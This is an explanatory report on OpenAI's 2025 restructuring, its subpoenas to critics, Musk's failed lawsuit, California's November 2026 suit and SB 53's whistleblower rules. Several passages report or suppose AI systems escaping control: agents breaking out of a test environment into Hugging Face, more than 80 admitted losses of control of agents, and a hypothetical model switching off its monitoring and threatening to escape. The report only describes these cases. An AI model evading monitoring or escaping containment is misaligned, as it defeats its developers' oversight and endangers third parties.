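In August 2025, while the attorneys general were still deciding, OpenAI began serving subpoenas on groups that had criticised the restructuring, as part of its litigation with Musk. A subpoena is a legal order to give evidence, which a party to a lawsuit can use to get documents from outsiders. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) identified at least seven nonprofits that had received them.

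In *OpenAI #15*, Mowshowitz reprints OpenAI's nine requests to Encode. In several, OpenAI asked about money from Musk, or contact with him or with Meta and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. It also made much broader requests, for the source, amount and date of every contribution to Encode, and for all documents and communications about OpenAI's governance, any change to it, or SB 53, which was then a bill that Encode supported.

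Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said a sheriff's deputy delivered a subpoena from OpenAI to his home as he and his wife sat down to dinner. He said Musk did not fund Encode and had never spoken to it, and he thought OpenAI was using the lawsuit to intimidate its critics. Encode objected to handing over private communications and, according to Calvin, never got a reply. Tyler Johnston, the only employee of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, received similar demands in Oklahoma. He said he would gladly have told OpenAI that Musk did not fund him, but that it had in effect asked for a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee his group had spoken to about the restructuring.

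Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, publicly defended the subpoenas. He found it odd that a safety group would side with Musk, and said OpenAI wanted to know whether competitors were funding or coordinating its critics. He argued that Encode had entered the litigation by filing a brief and should have expected questions. He said lawyers normally begin with broad requests and negotiate narrower ones. He added that off-duty deputies often work as process servers, and that this one had called Calvin beforehand. He also denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53. The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* reports a similar explanation from OpenAI lawyer Ann O'Leary, who said the aim was to expose conflicts of interest.

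Michael Page, a former litigator who had worked at OpenAI and helped with the April letter, wrote in reply to Kwon that filing an amicus brief does not make a group a party to a case, and that companies very rarely subpoena nonprofits for doing so. Encode's brief had already disclosed who funded the work. Three of the other groups, including the Midas Project, had filed no brief in Musk's case, but they had all campaigned against the restructuring.

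OpenAI was entitled to ask some of these questions. It had accused Musk of running a campaign of harassment, so evidence that he was secretly paying its critics would have been relevant. But that does not explain why it needed everything Encode had written about SB 53 or OpenAI's governance. Kwon may be right that lawyers expect to negotiate, but negotiating costs money, and Encode had three full-time staff. Timothy Lee, a journalist who had covered such litigation for 20 years, said he had never heard of a company behaving like this. He thought it plausible that OpenAI had hired aggressive lawyers and failed to supervise them. Kwon's defence makes that less likely, because he called the subpoenas routine rather than blaming the lawyers.

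The requests also put insiders at risk. Calvin said OpenAI had asked for his messages with its former employees, and current staff may also have contacted these groups in confidence. If the groups had complied, OpenAI could have learned which of its people had talked to them.

One current employee, Joshua Achiam, criticised the subpoenas openly. Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, had opposed the right-to-warn letter in 2024. He wrote that "this doesn't seem great" and that speaking up might put his whole career at risk. He said Musk was certainly out to get OpenAI, but the company must not become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". Achiam recalled the exit agreements, which he considered the company's worst crisis to date, and said OpenAI would lose the public's trust if it even seemed to target "the little guy".

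In April 2026, weeks before the trial of Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI's Kwon asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to investigate "improper and anti-competitive behavior" in Musk's efforts to block the restructuring, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026).

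## What did the opposition to the restructuring change?

The nonprofit kept legal control of OpenAI but lost its claim to profits above the investors' caps. OpenAI dropped its plan to end nonprofit control on 5 May 2025, twelve days after the former employees' open letter became public, and completed a revised restructuring that October. By then the attorneys general of California and Delaware had obtained written safety commitments from the company. When California sued OpenAI over safety in November 2026, it sued under ordinary state law rather than under those commitments.

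### The reversal of May 2025

Under the December 2024 plan, a new public benefit corporation would have run the business without answering to the nonprofit. OpenAI (2025) later said that the nonprofit would control the corporation and own a large part of it. Most of the plan did not change. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the for-profit subsidiary would still become a public benefit corporation and that OpenAI still planned to remove the cap on investors' returns.

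Bret Taylor, who chaired the nonprofit's board, called the revised structure "extremely close" to the existing one, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI to File Scaled-Back Restructuring That Keeps Nonprofit in Charge*. That was a fair description of who would be in charge, but the revision did change who would get the money. Altman said investors were happy to keep funding the company under the compromise. The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures as public benefit corporation under non-profit control* (2025) reports that SoftBank reaffirmed its commitment to invest up to $30 billion. This supports the former employees' suspicion that investors objected mainly to the profit caps, and that OpenAI could raise the money without ending the nonprofit's control.

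The two attorneys general still had to decide whether to oppose the revised plan, and they used the wait to press OpenAI on another subject. In September 2025 they met the company and wrote to its board about chatbots' inappropriate conversations with children and news reports linking similar conversations to suicides. They reminded the board that the restructuring was "subject to review", according to Mondaq's *Too Much Chatter?*

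### Who owns and controls OpenAI

Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings announced on 28 October that she would not object to OpenAI's recapitalization (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). California Attorney General Rob Bonta had reached the same position in a signed agreement with OpenAI dated 27 October (California Department of Justice, *Memorandum of Understanding*, 2025). Neither side can end the agreement without the other's written consent, and disputes under it go to the Superior Court in San Francisco.

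The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the subsidiary became OpenAI Group PBC. Microsoft received 27 per cent of the corporation, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025). The foundation held about 26 per cent when the deal closed, and employees, former employees and other investors held the rest. The foundation's ordinary shares were too few to give it control, so it controls the company through a special class of shares called Class N.

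As long as the foundation holds the Class N shares, only its board can appoint the corporation's directors, and it can also remove them. The corporation needs the foundation's written approval to change its stated mission, sell the company or issue most kinds of new shares that carry a vote on directors.

The foundation's board may also give up the Class N shares. The foundation must tell California's attorney general at least 21 days before it consents to a change of control, or to a charter amendment that ends its sole right to appoint directors. The attorney general can hire experts to review such a proposal at the foundation's expense. He has no veto, but the notice period would give him time to go to court.

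CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported that critics saw many loopholes in the deal. The largest may be that the same people can sit on the boards of both the foundation and the corporation. The memorandum requires the chair of the safety committee to stay off the corporation's board, and gave OpenAI a year to ensure that at least one other foundation director was also off it. The remaining foundation directors can supervise a company they also run. They must take annual training on their duties to each board, but the corporation's chief compliance officer helps provide it.

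### The safety committee

The foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees safety in the development and release of models. It can order OpenAI to reduce a risk, and can halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. A contract between the foundation and the corporation must also give the committee an effective right to approve the corporation's actions on safety and security. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, may attend all the corporation's board meetings and receives the information the board regularly gets.

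Most of these powers already existed. The foundation's board had set out the committee's authority in September 2024, and the memorandum describes the approval right as consistent with existing practice. California mainly gained a requirement that OpenAI give notice before materially changing the committee's authority.

A stronger protection requires the corporation's directors to consider only the mission on safety and security matters, rather than balance it against shareholders' financial interests as they usually would. But the memorandum does not define which decisions count as safety and security matters, and many are also commercial. If OpenAI wants to launch a model in March to beat a rival, and its testers want until May, the directors could treat the launch date as a business matter.

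### What replaced the profit caps

The foundation now holds conventional shares, and all shareholders share proportionally in any increase in the company's value, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Investors therefore keep any gains above their old caps, whereas those gains would previously have gone to the nonprofit.

The foundation also gained from the exchange, because its shares rise in value as soon as the company does, without waiting for any investor to reach a cap. At the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit, the court heard that the for-profit arm had generated about $200 billion in value for the nonprofit, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. The foundation is probably better off than it was under the caps if OpenAI is merely a very successful company, but likely worse off if AGI brings the enormous profits the founders designed the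 caps for. OpenAI gave the foundation a right to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, which could make up part of the difference.

### How the terms compare with the demands

The April letter had listed six safeguards that the original plan would remove or endanger. The signatories had also asked for a stronger nonprofit board.

| What the former employees wanted | The October 2025 terms |
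|---|---|
| Profit ranks below the charitable purpose | Yes on safety and security; on other matters the corporation's directors balance the two |
| Leaders owe the purpose a duty that attorneys general can enforce | Yes for the foundation's directors; only indirectly for the corporation's |
| Investors' profits have a cap, and the nonprofit owns the excess | No |
| Most directors are independent | Yes for the corporation, but its own board judges who is independent |
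| AGI belongs to the nonprofit | No; the foundation can use the corporation's research and models where it reasonably needs them |
| OpenAI promises to stop competing and assist a safer project | The corporation must publish the Charter, which contains the promise |
| The nonprofit's board has its own staff and budget | Partly; the corporation must supply reasonable staff and resources without charge |
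| Any director who undermined the decision on the restructuring leaves | Not in the memorandum |

The second safeguard has weakened because the mission now depends on two boards. If the corporation's directors neglected the mission, the attorneys general might have to press the foundation to replace them, and many of them could also be directors of the foundation.

After the profit caps, the opposition's clearest defeat was over who would own AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods expire in 2030, or earlier if AGI is verified, according to Fortune (2025). But the memorandum does not give AGI to the foundation, so the corporation would presumably own it.

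OpenAI's directors can still keep the promise to assist a safer project, which former employees had argued shareholders would make impossible. If the directors stopped competing because the race had become unsafe, they could defend the decision to angry shareholders by citing the rule that they must consider only the mission on safety questions. The rule does not require them to keep the promise.

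### How much of this did the insiders cause?

Altman told employees that the board had reversed course "after hearing from civic leaders" and talking to the offices of the two attorneys general, Fortune (2025) reported. He did not mention former employees. A chief executive has little reason to credit people who have just accused him of betraying the company's mission, so the omission doesn't show that they had no influence. But his account is plausible, because the attorneys general, unlike former employees, could go to court to block the deal.

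The timing also suggests that officials mattered more. Jennings had opened her review in October 2024, and Bonta said his office had spent a year and a half on its investigation (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). Both inquiries therefore began well before the former employees' letter and court brief. Twelve days is also a short time to redesign a company and satisfy its investors, so OpenAI had probably begun to reconsider before the letter appeared.

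The content of the deal is better evidence that the insiders had influence. They had argued that control mattered more than price, and the attorneys general insisted on control. The San Francisco Foundation's *Petition Complaint to AG re Open AIs Violations of Charitable Trust*, the California coalition's petition, had instead asked for charitable assets to be transferred to independent nonprofits, which did not happen. However, state lawyers could have concluded on their own that control was essential by reading OpenAI's founding documents. The rule requiring protections for teenagers more likely reflects the attorneys general's own concerns about chatbots.

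Musk's lawsuit put separate pressure on OpenAI. In April 2025 California declined to join it, saying it did not see how his action served the state's public interest (Mathew, 2025, *California attorney general declines to join Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*). The suit still gave OpenAI a reason to avoid a structure that looked like abandoning a charity. Musk did not think the final deal met his objections. His lawyer, Marc Toberoff, said the attorneys general could not "sanitize OpenAI's unlawful conduct" with a hasty agreement.

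Investors got the ordinary shares they wanted. The result looks like a bargain in which officials secured control in exchange for letting investors have the profits. The former employees could describe from experience what OpenAI had promised its staff, which probably made it harder for the officials to accept less. There is no good evidence that the officials would have accepted less without them.

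### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk's case went to trial in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026. He accused OpenAI, Altman and Greg Brockman of breaking a charitable trust and enriching themselves, and accused Microsoft of helping. He wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman, unwind the restructuring and make OpenAI pay its nonprofit more than $130 billion (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *Musk loses case against OpenAI*). The other reports of the trial put the sum at $150 billion.

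On 18 May, after about 90 minutes of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Elon Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims. She said substantial evidence supported the jury's finding.

Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two years for unjust enrichment, as The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* explains. For the first claim, any harm had to have occurred after August 2021. Musk said he understood the full extent of OpenAI's transformation only in 2023, but the jury found that he knew about the conduct he complained of as early as 2021.

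Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable mission, although the company's lawyer, William Savitt, said after the verdict that it had been faithful to that mission. Musk correctly said that he had lost on timing, but he also said that nobody who followed the case closely could doubt that Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity. That was wrong, because two law professors, Daniel Hemel and John Coates, had testified that they saw no problem with the for-profit arm.

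The former employees' main argument remains untested. Gonzalez Rogers refused their brief in 2025, and the case ended without a ruling on whether a charity formed to make AGI safe may give up control of its business. The verdict depended on what Musk knew and when, so it also left open whether an attorney general could bring a similar claim.

Musk promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. In July, International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) still described the appeal as planned. xAI had by then filed an appeal against OpenAI, but in a different lawsuit, over alleged theft of data-centre secrets.

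### Have the safety commitments been used?

There is no public sign that the safety committee has ordered OpenAI to halt a release. OpenAI did stop some work in August 2026, after it judged that its forthcoming Astra model might have reached a critical level of hacking ability. It paused one kind of training for two weeks and kept on hold its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* attributes these decisions to the company and does not mention the committee. The committee may have pressed for the pauses in private, but outsiders can't tell.

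OpenAI was also rewriting the Preparedness Framework, which contains its risk thresholds. That makes it more valuable that the committee can stop a release regardless of those thresholds. Without that power, managers could permit a launch by changing the thresholds.

However, the power to stop releases cannot prevent harm during testing. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face. The committee could not have prevented this by blocking a launch, because the models were experimental. But its authority also covers development, so it could have required better isolation or monitoring during tests.

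EyesOnOpenAI (2026), a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic organisations, had already urged Bonta in May 2026 to revisit the agreement in light of evidence from Musk's trial. Bonta opened a formal investigation after the Hugging Face attack and served OpenAI with a subpoena around the start of October. But his office's announcement, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Department of Justice, 2026), described an inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and compliance with California law, and did not mention the memorandum.

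### California's lawsuit of November 2026

On 16 November Bonta sued both the foundation and the corporation in San Francisco. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes two legal claims.

The first is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. According to the state, OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. International Business Times' *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out that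 these were cases the company itself reported, not confirmed cyberattacks.

The second claim is for public nuisance, which in California means harm to a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the danger to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe testing.

Bonta wants a judge to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. He also seeks penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court found that each of the two defendants committed 80 violations, the penalties would total only $400,000. A court might count the violations differently, but an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the fines.

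OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the state was singling the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. He also denied that the company had stonewalled investigators. No court has yet ruled on the state's allegations.

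Bonta's case depends on attributing the attack to OpenAI's lack of competence. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reported that he dismissed talk of rogue AI as science fiction and called the attack "the predictable result of an internal culture at OpenAI" that puts growth ahead of safety. Yet the state also quotes current and former OpenAI employees who warned of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". They were worried about rapid gains in AI capabilities, which changing one company's culture might not slow.

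Neither of the state's claims is for breach of the 2025 memorandum. In the introduction to its complaint, the state accuses OpenAI of breaking its own internal policies and misleading the public, but does not cite the promises it negotiated a year earlier. One likely reason is that those promises mostly concern who makes decisions and what they may consider. OpenAI did not promise in the memorandum that its test environments would be secure. To prove a breach, the state might have to show that the corporation's directors weighed shareholders' profits in a safety decision, or that managers bypassed the committee.

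That would take internal records, and California complains that OpenAI has answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. In *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026), Stanford law professor Daniel Ho says the exchange of evidence before trial might give a fuller account of what happened. It might also show what the safety committee knew about earlier escapes and whether it tried to stop the tests, unless the two sides settle first.

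## Whom does California's frontier AI law protect, and for saying what?

Any California employee of a frontier AI company may report a violation of law to the authorities, including a violation of SB 53. If the company is doing something dangerous that breaks no law, SB 53 protects only covered employees, whose work includes dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report the danger to a manager or a government official, but not to a newspaper. Contractors generally have no protection in either case.

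Earlier drafts would have protected many more people. The bill's author narrowed them in the last weeks before it passed.

### The bill that Newsom vetoed

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, first tried to regulate frontier AI in 2024 with a much tougher bill, SB 1047. Before training a frontier model, a developer would have needed safety protocols and a way to shut the model down, according to *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the later bill. The developer would also have had to hire outside auditors, and could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

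SB 1047 also contained protections for whistleblowers, including contractors, and the insiders had some influence on this part of the bill. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection began its analysis of the bill by quoting the right-to-warn letter. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had helped organise that letter, supported the bill. He believed that the employees developing advanced AI were best placed to guard against its dangers, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024).

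OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter to Wiener that August, but stressed its support for federal regulation. On 9 September, with the bill on Governor Gavin Newsom's desk, about 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta issued a statement supporting it, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* put the number at 113. The signatories included Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Jan Leike and Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah. They were a small minority of the four companies' staff, but 37 of them worked for companies that opposed the bill: 19 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and three at Meta.

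Newsom vetoed SB 1047 later that month, objecting that it regulated only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" while smaller models became just as dangerous. That objection concerned which models to regulate and was not a reason to leave whistleblowers unprotected. He then asked a group of experts to recommend a better approach.

### How SB 53 began

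Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, five months before the experts reported. At first it contained only whistleblower protections and a plan for a public computing cluster. AGORA's *California SB 53 March 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the early text, defines "employee" to include corporate officers, as well as contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on risk.

According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53* (2025), the bill's sponsors argued that existing law left AI workers unprotected, because dangerous behaviour in a nearly unregulated industry might be legal. It also records that the committee had received no timely opposition by its April hearing.

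The governor's experts published their report in June 2025. The computer scientists Fei-Fei Li and Jennifer Tour Chayes led the group with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The experts pointed out that a company could violate its own safety policy when releasing a model without breaking any law. They suggested that legislators consider protecting good-faith reports of risk as well as reports of lawbreaking. According to the San Francisco Public Press, a nonprofit newsroom, they also favoured protecting contractors and third parties.

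Wiener responded by adding a second part to the bill, which would require the largest developers to publish safety plans, report serious incidents and tell the truth about catastrophic risk. This also helped whistleblowers, because employees could report a company for violating any of these new duties.

### What the final bargaining removed

The July version still covered employees generally. It also forbade contracts that would stop outside evaluators or their staff from reporting a catastrophic risk to the authorities, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's earlier analysis, *SB 53* (2025). Wiener then agreed to amendments, which he published on 5 September, eight days before the legislature passed the bill. The table compares the rules on reporting a danger that breaks no law.

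| | March 2025 | July 2025 | As enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who may report** | Employees, officers, and contractors and advisers working on risk | Employees; no contract could silence outside evaluators | Covered employees only |
| **People killed or seriously injured** | More than 100 | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| **Property damage** | Over $1 billion | Over $1 billion | Over $1 billion |
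| **How the harm must arise** | No limit to one incident | One incident, scheme or course of conduct | One incident |
| **Cyberattacks** | Any | Any that a model carries out or assists | Only those with no meaningful human oversight |
| **What the employee must believe** | The company's activities pose the risk | The company's activities pose the risk | The risk creates a "specific and substantial danger" to the public |

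One amendment helped whistleblowers by halving the threshold for deaths and injuries, but the rest narrowed the law. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), which tracks the bill's successive versions, shows that "an employee" became "a covered employee" throughout the whistleblower provisions. In its September analysis, the Assembly committee warned that people who test or audit models from outside would have no protection. The amendments also removed a requirement that labs undergo independent audits starting in 2030, which would have given the state a second source of information about them.

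It is still unclear who asked for the narrower definition. Adam Billen of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, told legislators that the final amendments came from negotiations with the governor's administration and other stakeholders, according to CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). His colleague Sunny Gandhi told the San Francisco Public Press that AI companies had pressed Wiener's team about the harm protected insiders could do by revealing proprietary information. Wiener said he could not recall the details, and his office declined to name the people involved.

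At the same hearing, Wiener said that anyone at an AI lab who saw something dangerous should be able to speak without fearing retribution. By then his bill no longer gave most lab staff that protection. The committee approved the bill 12 to 1. The Assembly then passed it 59 to 7 and the Senate 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and Newsom signed it on 29 September.

Anthropic and the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit Kokotajlo leads, supported the bill. The committee cautioned that some supporters might not have had time to reconsider after the late changes. Oakland Privacy, a transparency group, later said it was disappointed with the result.

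### Which companies must obey it

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 calculations. The count includes any later training that refines the model. All frontier developers must respect the whistleblower protections, but only large ones must provide an anonymous reporting channel. A developer is large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

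In January 2026, OpenAI and xAI were the only publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI counted as large, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. More companies almost certainly qualify now. xAI is now part of SpaceX, and because the law counts affiliates' revenue, xAI is very probably a large developer too. Anthropic, Google and Meta all earn far more than $500 million, so each would become a large developer as soon as it began training a model above the computing threshold. Anthropic and Google have very probably crossed that threshold, because their 2026 models are much more powerful than their predecessors. Anthropic expected to be covered, since it told legislators in 2025 that the bill would govern developers like itself.

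Whether SB 53 covers Meta is less certain. The law does not require companies to publish how much computing power they used, or the state to keep a list of frontier developers. An employee may therefore have to work out whether the law applies to their employer before relying on it.

Once a company qualifies, its covered employees may report a danger from any of its general-purpose models, including smaller ones. But the protections are part of California employment law, so LawAI thinks they apply only to people whose employment contracts fall under that law. A Google DeepMind researcher in London would probably have to rely on British law.

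### Reporting a violation

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code already protected every employee who reported what they had "reasonable cause to believe" was a violation of law, even if they were honestly and reasonably mistaken. The report may go to a government agency, a manager, or a colleague with the authority to investigate or correct the problem.

SB 53 did not change that section, but it gave lab employees much more to report. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the full text. A large frontier developer must now publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. It must also publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new frontier model. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith.

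The law's greatest benefit to insiders is that they can report a company for breaking its own published plan. Before 2026, an engineer who learned that nobody had run the biological-weapons test her company had promised might have struggled to name a law the company had broken. Now, if the test is part of the company's published plan, skipping it violates SB 53, and she may report it to the attorney general whatever her job is. The company could face a penalty of up to $1 million.

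The same is true of the lab in Bullock and Arnold's scenario, which misdescribed the results of a test for hacking ability. Its false public statement would now probably by itself violate the law.

Companies must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. An employee who has reasonable cause to believe that the company missed a deadline may report that too. But most kinds of critical safety incident involve harm that has already happened. The exception, which requires no harm, is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

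This route's weakness is that each company writes its own safety plan. SB 53 lists the subjects the plan must address but sets no standard for how safe a model has to be. Employees have fewer violations to report if the plan is vague, and a company can drop a commitment as long as it publishes the new plan and a justification within 30 days.

### Reporting a danger that breaks no law

Sections 1107 to 1107.2 of the Labor Code, which SB 53 added, protect some reports of danger even if the company has broken no law. The employee making the report must be "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". A member of a team that tests models for dangerous abilities should qualify easily. LawAI thinks the definition might also include information-security staff, because in this part of the law a critical safety incident includes a theft of model weights that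 causes loss of property. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and whoever has them can run the model. Read narrowly, the definition might cover only the safety staff who work on catastrophic risks. No court has settled the question, so many employees cannot be sure whether they are protected.

The danger must also result from a catastrophic risk. This means a foreseeable and material risk that one of the company's models will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do one of three things:

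- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The law excludes some harms, however large. Under section 1107.2, a fall in the value of shares does not count towards the $1 billion. The San Francisco Public Press mistakenly took this to mean that a whistleblower could not sue over such a loss. The law also leaves out risks from information that is already publicly available in much the same form, and risks from lawful activities of the federal government. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, objects to the federal exception because the nuclear tests in Nevada were lawful and still killed people.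 The exception could matter a great deal to staff whose models the military uses.

The second item on the list creates the strangest gap. Suppose a safety tester finds that a model can shut down a regional power grid. The tester can report a catastrophic risk if the model might do this on its own, but not if the likelier danger is that criminals will direct it, because an attack with human oversight would not count, however many people it killed. The July version would have covered both cases.

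### Where a report may go

Inside the company, a covered employee may report a danger to a manager or to a covered colleague who can investigate or fix it. Outside the company, the report may go to a federal authority or the attorney general. The employee does not have to try the company first. Luskin wonders whether "Attorney General" means California's or the US attorney general, but this should make little difference, since the US attorney general is a federal authority anyway. Neither Luskin nor LawAI can tell whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority, which is a more serious problem because an employee who told a senator's staff about a dangerous model might learn only in court whether the law protected that report.

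Large frontier developers must also give covered employees a reasonable way to report anonymously inside the company. The company must give the person who made the report monthly updates on its investigation and any action it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any accused of wrongdoing in the report. The board therefore gets some of the information it would have received under the right-to-warn letter's proposals, but the reports and responses don't automatically go to a regulator or an independent expert.

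LawAI identifies several ways the channel could fail. The law does not define "reasonable", so a company might let its own lawyers run the channel, although their duty is to the company. The law also does not expressly forbid the company from trying to identify an anonymous reporter, which would be easier if only a small safety team could use the channel. An employee needs only good faith to use the channel, but needs reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. Someone who reports an honest but poorly supported fear and is then identified could therefore be punished and have no claim under section 1107.1.

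Companies must tell covered employees about these rights by posting a notice at work or sending a written one every year. They may not use a contract to prevent a covered employee from making a protected report. A clause like the one in OpenAI's old exit agreement, which required the company's consent before an employee disclosed confidential information, could not block a report to the attorney general. SB 53 does not protect public criticism of the company, so it would not prevent a contract from banning it. The law defines a covered employee by the person's responsibilities at work, so it is unclear how far it helps people who have already left.

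### What happens after retaliation

Suppose a safety tester reports a catastrophic risk, and a month later the company fires her, citing her performance. To win in court, she must first show that her report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the dismissal, though it need not have been the main one. The company, which holds the personnel files, must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have dismissed her for legitimate and independent reasons even if she had not reported the risk.

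She can also ask for a temporary court order while the case continues. A judge may grant one if there is reasonable cause to believe the company broke the law, and must consider whether the retaliation would frighten other covered employees into silence. The order stays in force if the company appeals, but it doesn't prevent the company from disciplining her for unrelated conduct. A quick order could matter more than later compensation to a foreign employee whose visa depends on the job.

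If she wins, the court may order the company to pay her legal fees. The law does not specify what else she can recover. Luskin complains that it omits back pay, compensation and punitive damages, which whistleblower laws typically provide, and that it allows companies to send disputes to private arbitration. LawAI, however, expects that a successful employee would be entitled to damages under the rest of the Labor Code. That may well be right, since SB 53 preserves the remedies in other laws, but the first employee to seek those damages may have to establish in court that she is entitled to them.

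The state can fine a company at most $10,000 per violation of the whistleblower rules, a maximum that LawAI notes SB 53 left unchanged. A company with $500 million in annual revenue, the minimum for a large frontier developer, takes in $10,000 about every ten minutes. The state could fine it up to $1 million for failing to publish its safety plan. An employee's lawsuit and the publicity around it would probably deter a company more than the $10,000 fine.

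### Five cases

**A safety engineer who fears loss of control** might find that a model she tests for a frontier developer has learned to switch off the software that monitors it. She thinks it could soon escape onto outside computers and attack hospitals. She is a covered employee and evading control is on the list, so she may tell her manager or the attorney general before anyone is hurt. SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident, which mostly requires harm, helps decide who is covered but does not limit the dangers those people may report. The San Francisco Public Press misread the law when it reported that SB 53 generally protects people only after harm has occurred.

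She still needs evidence that connects the model's behaviour to a disaster on the required scale. An engineer who reported one of the escapes that OpenAI has admitted would have to explain how something similar could cause enough deaths, injuries or damage to meet the threshold. An engineer who believes that no company can control superintelligence would have a harder case. She might sincerely expect everyone to die, but a court could decide that her fear was too general to be a "specific and substantial danger".

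**A sales employee with the same fear** sees the engineer's results in an internal message and sends them to the attorney general. The danger and the evidence are the same, but managing such risks is not part of his job, so section 1107.1 does not protect him. The company could fire him for the report unless he can also point to a violation.

He might find one if the model had disabled its monitoring in ordinary use and the company had failed to report this within 15 days. He could then report the missed deadline under section 1102.5. He could do the same if the company had publicly assured customers that its models never evaded monitoring. He would need to know the law well enough to see this before he wrote to anyone. Luskin adds that California courts let employees sue over dismissals that violate public policy. That might help him even without a violation of SB 53, but few people would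 want to risk their job on it.

**A contractor who tests models.** Frontier companies often hire outsiders to attack their models to find weaknesses. A self-employed tester who finds the same fault is not an employee, so neither section protects her. The company can end her contract, and other labs can refuse to hire her. LawAI thinks she might persuade a court that she was really an employee if she worked full-time for one lab on a long contract.

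SB 53 does let any member of the public report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services, so she can report her findings there if the model's behaviour amounts to one. But the office is required to review only reports from companies. This is the law's least defensible gap, because her work is almost identical to the engineer's and she may have better evidence than most of the lab's employees.

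A safety engineer might think that a model controlling machinery at a chemical plant could evade its operators and kill about forty workers. The engineer is a covered employee, but the risk falls below SB 53's threshold for catastrophic risk. The company's published plan may not help the engineer either, because SB 53 requires it to address only catastrophic risks.

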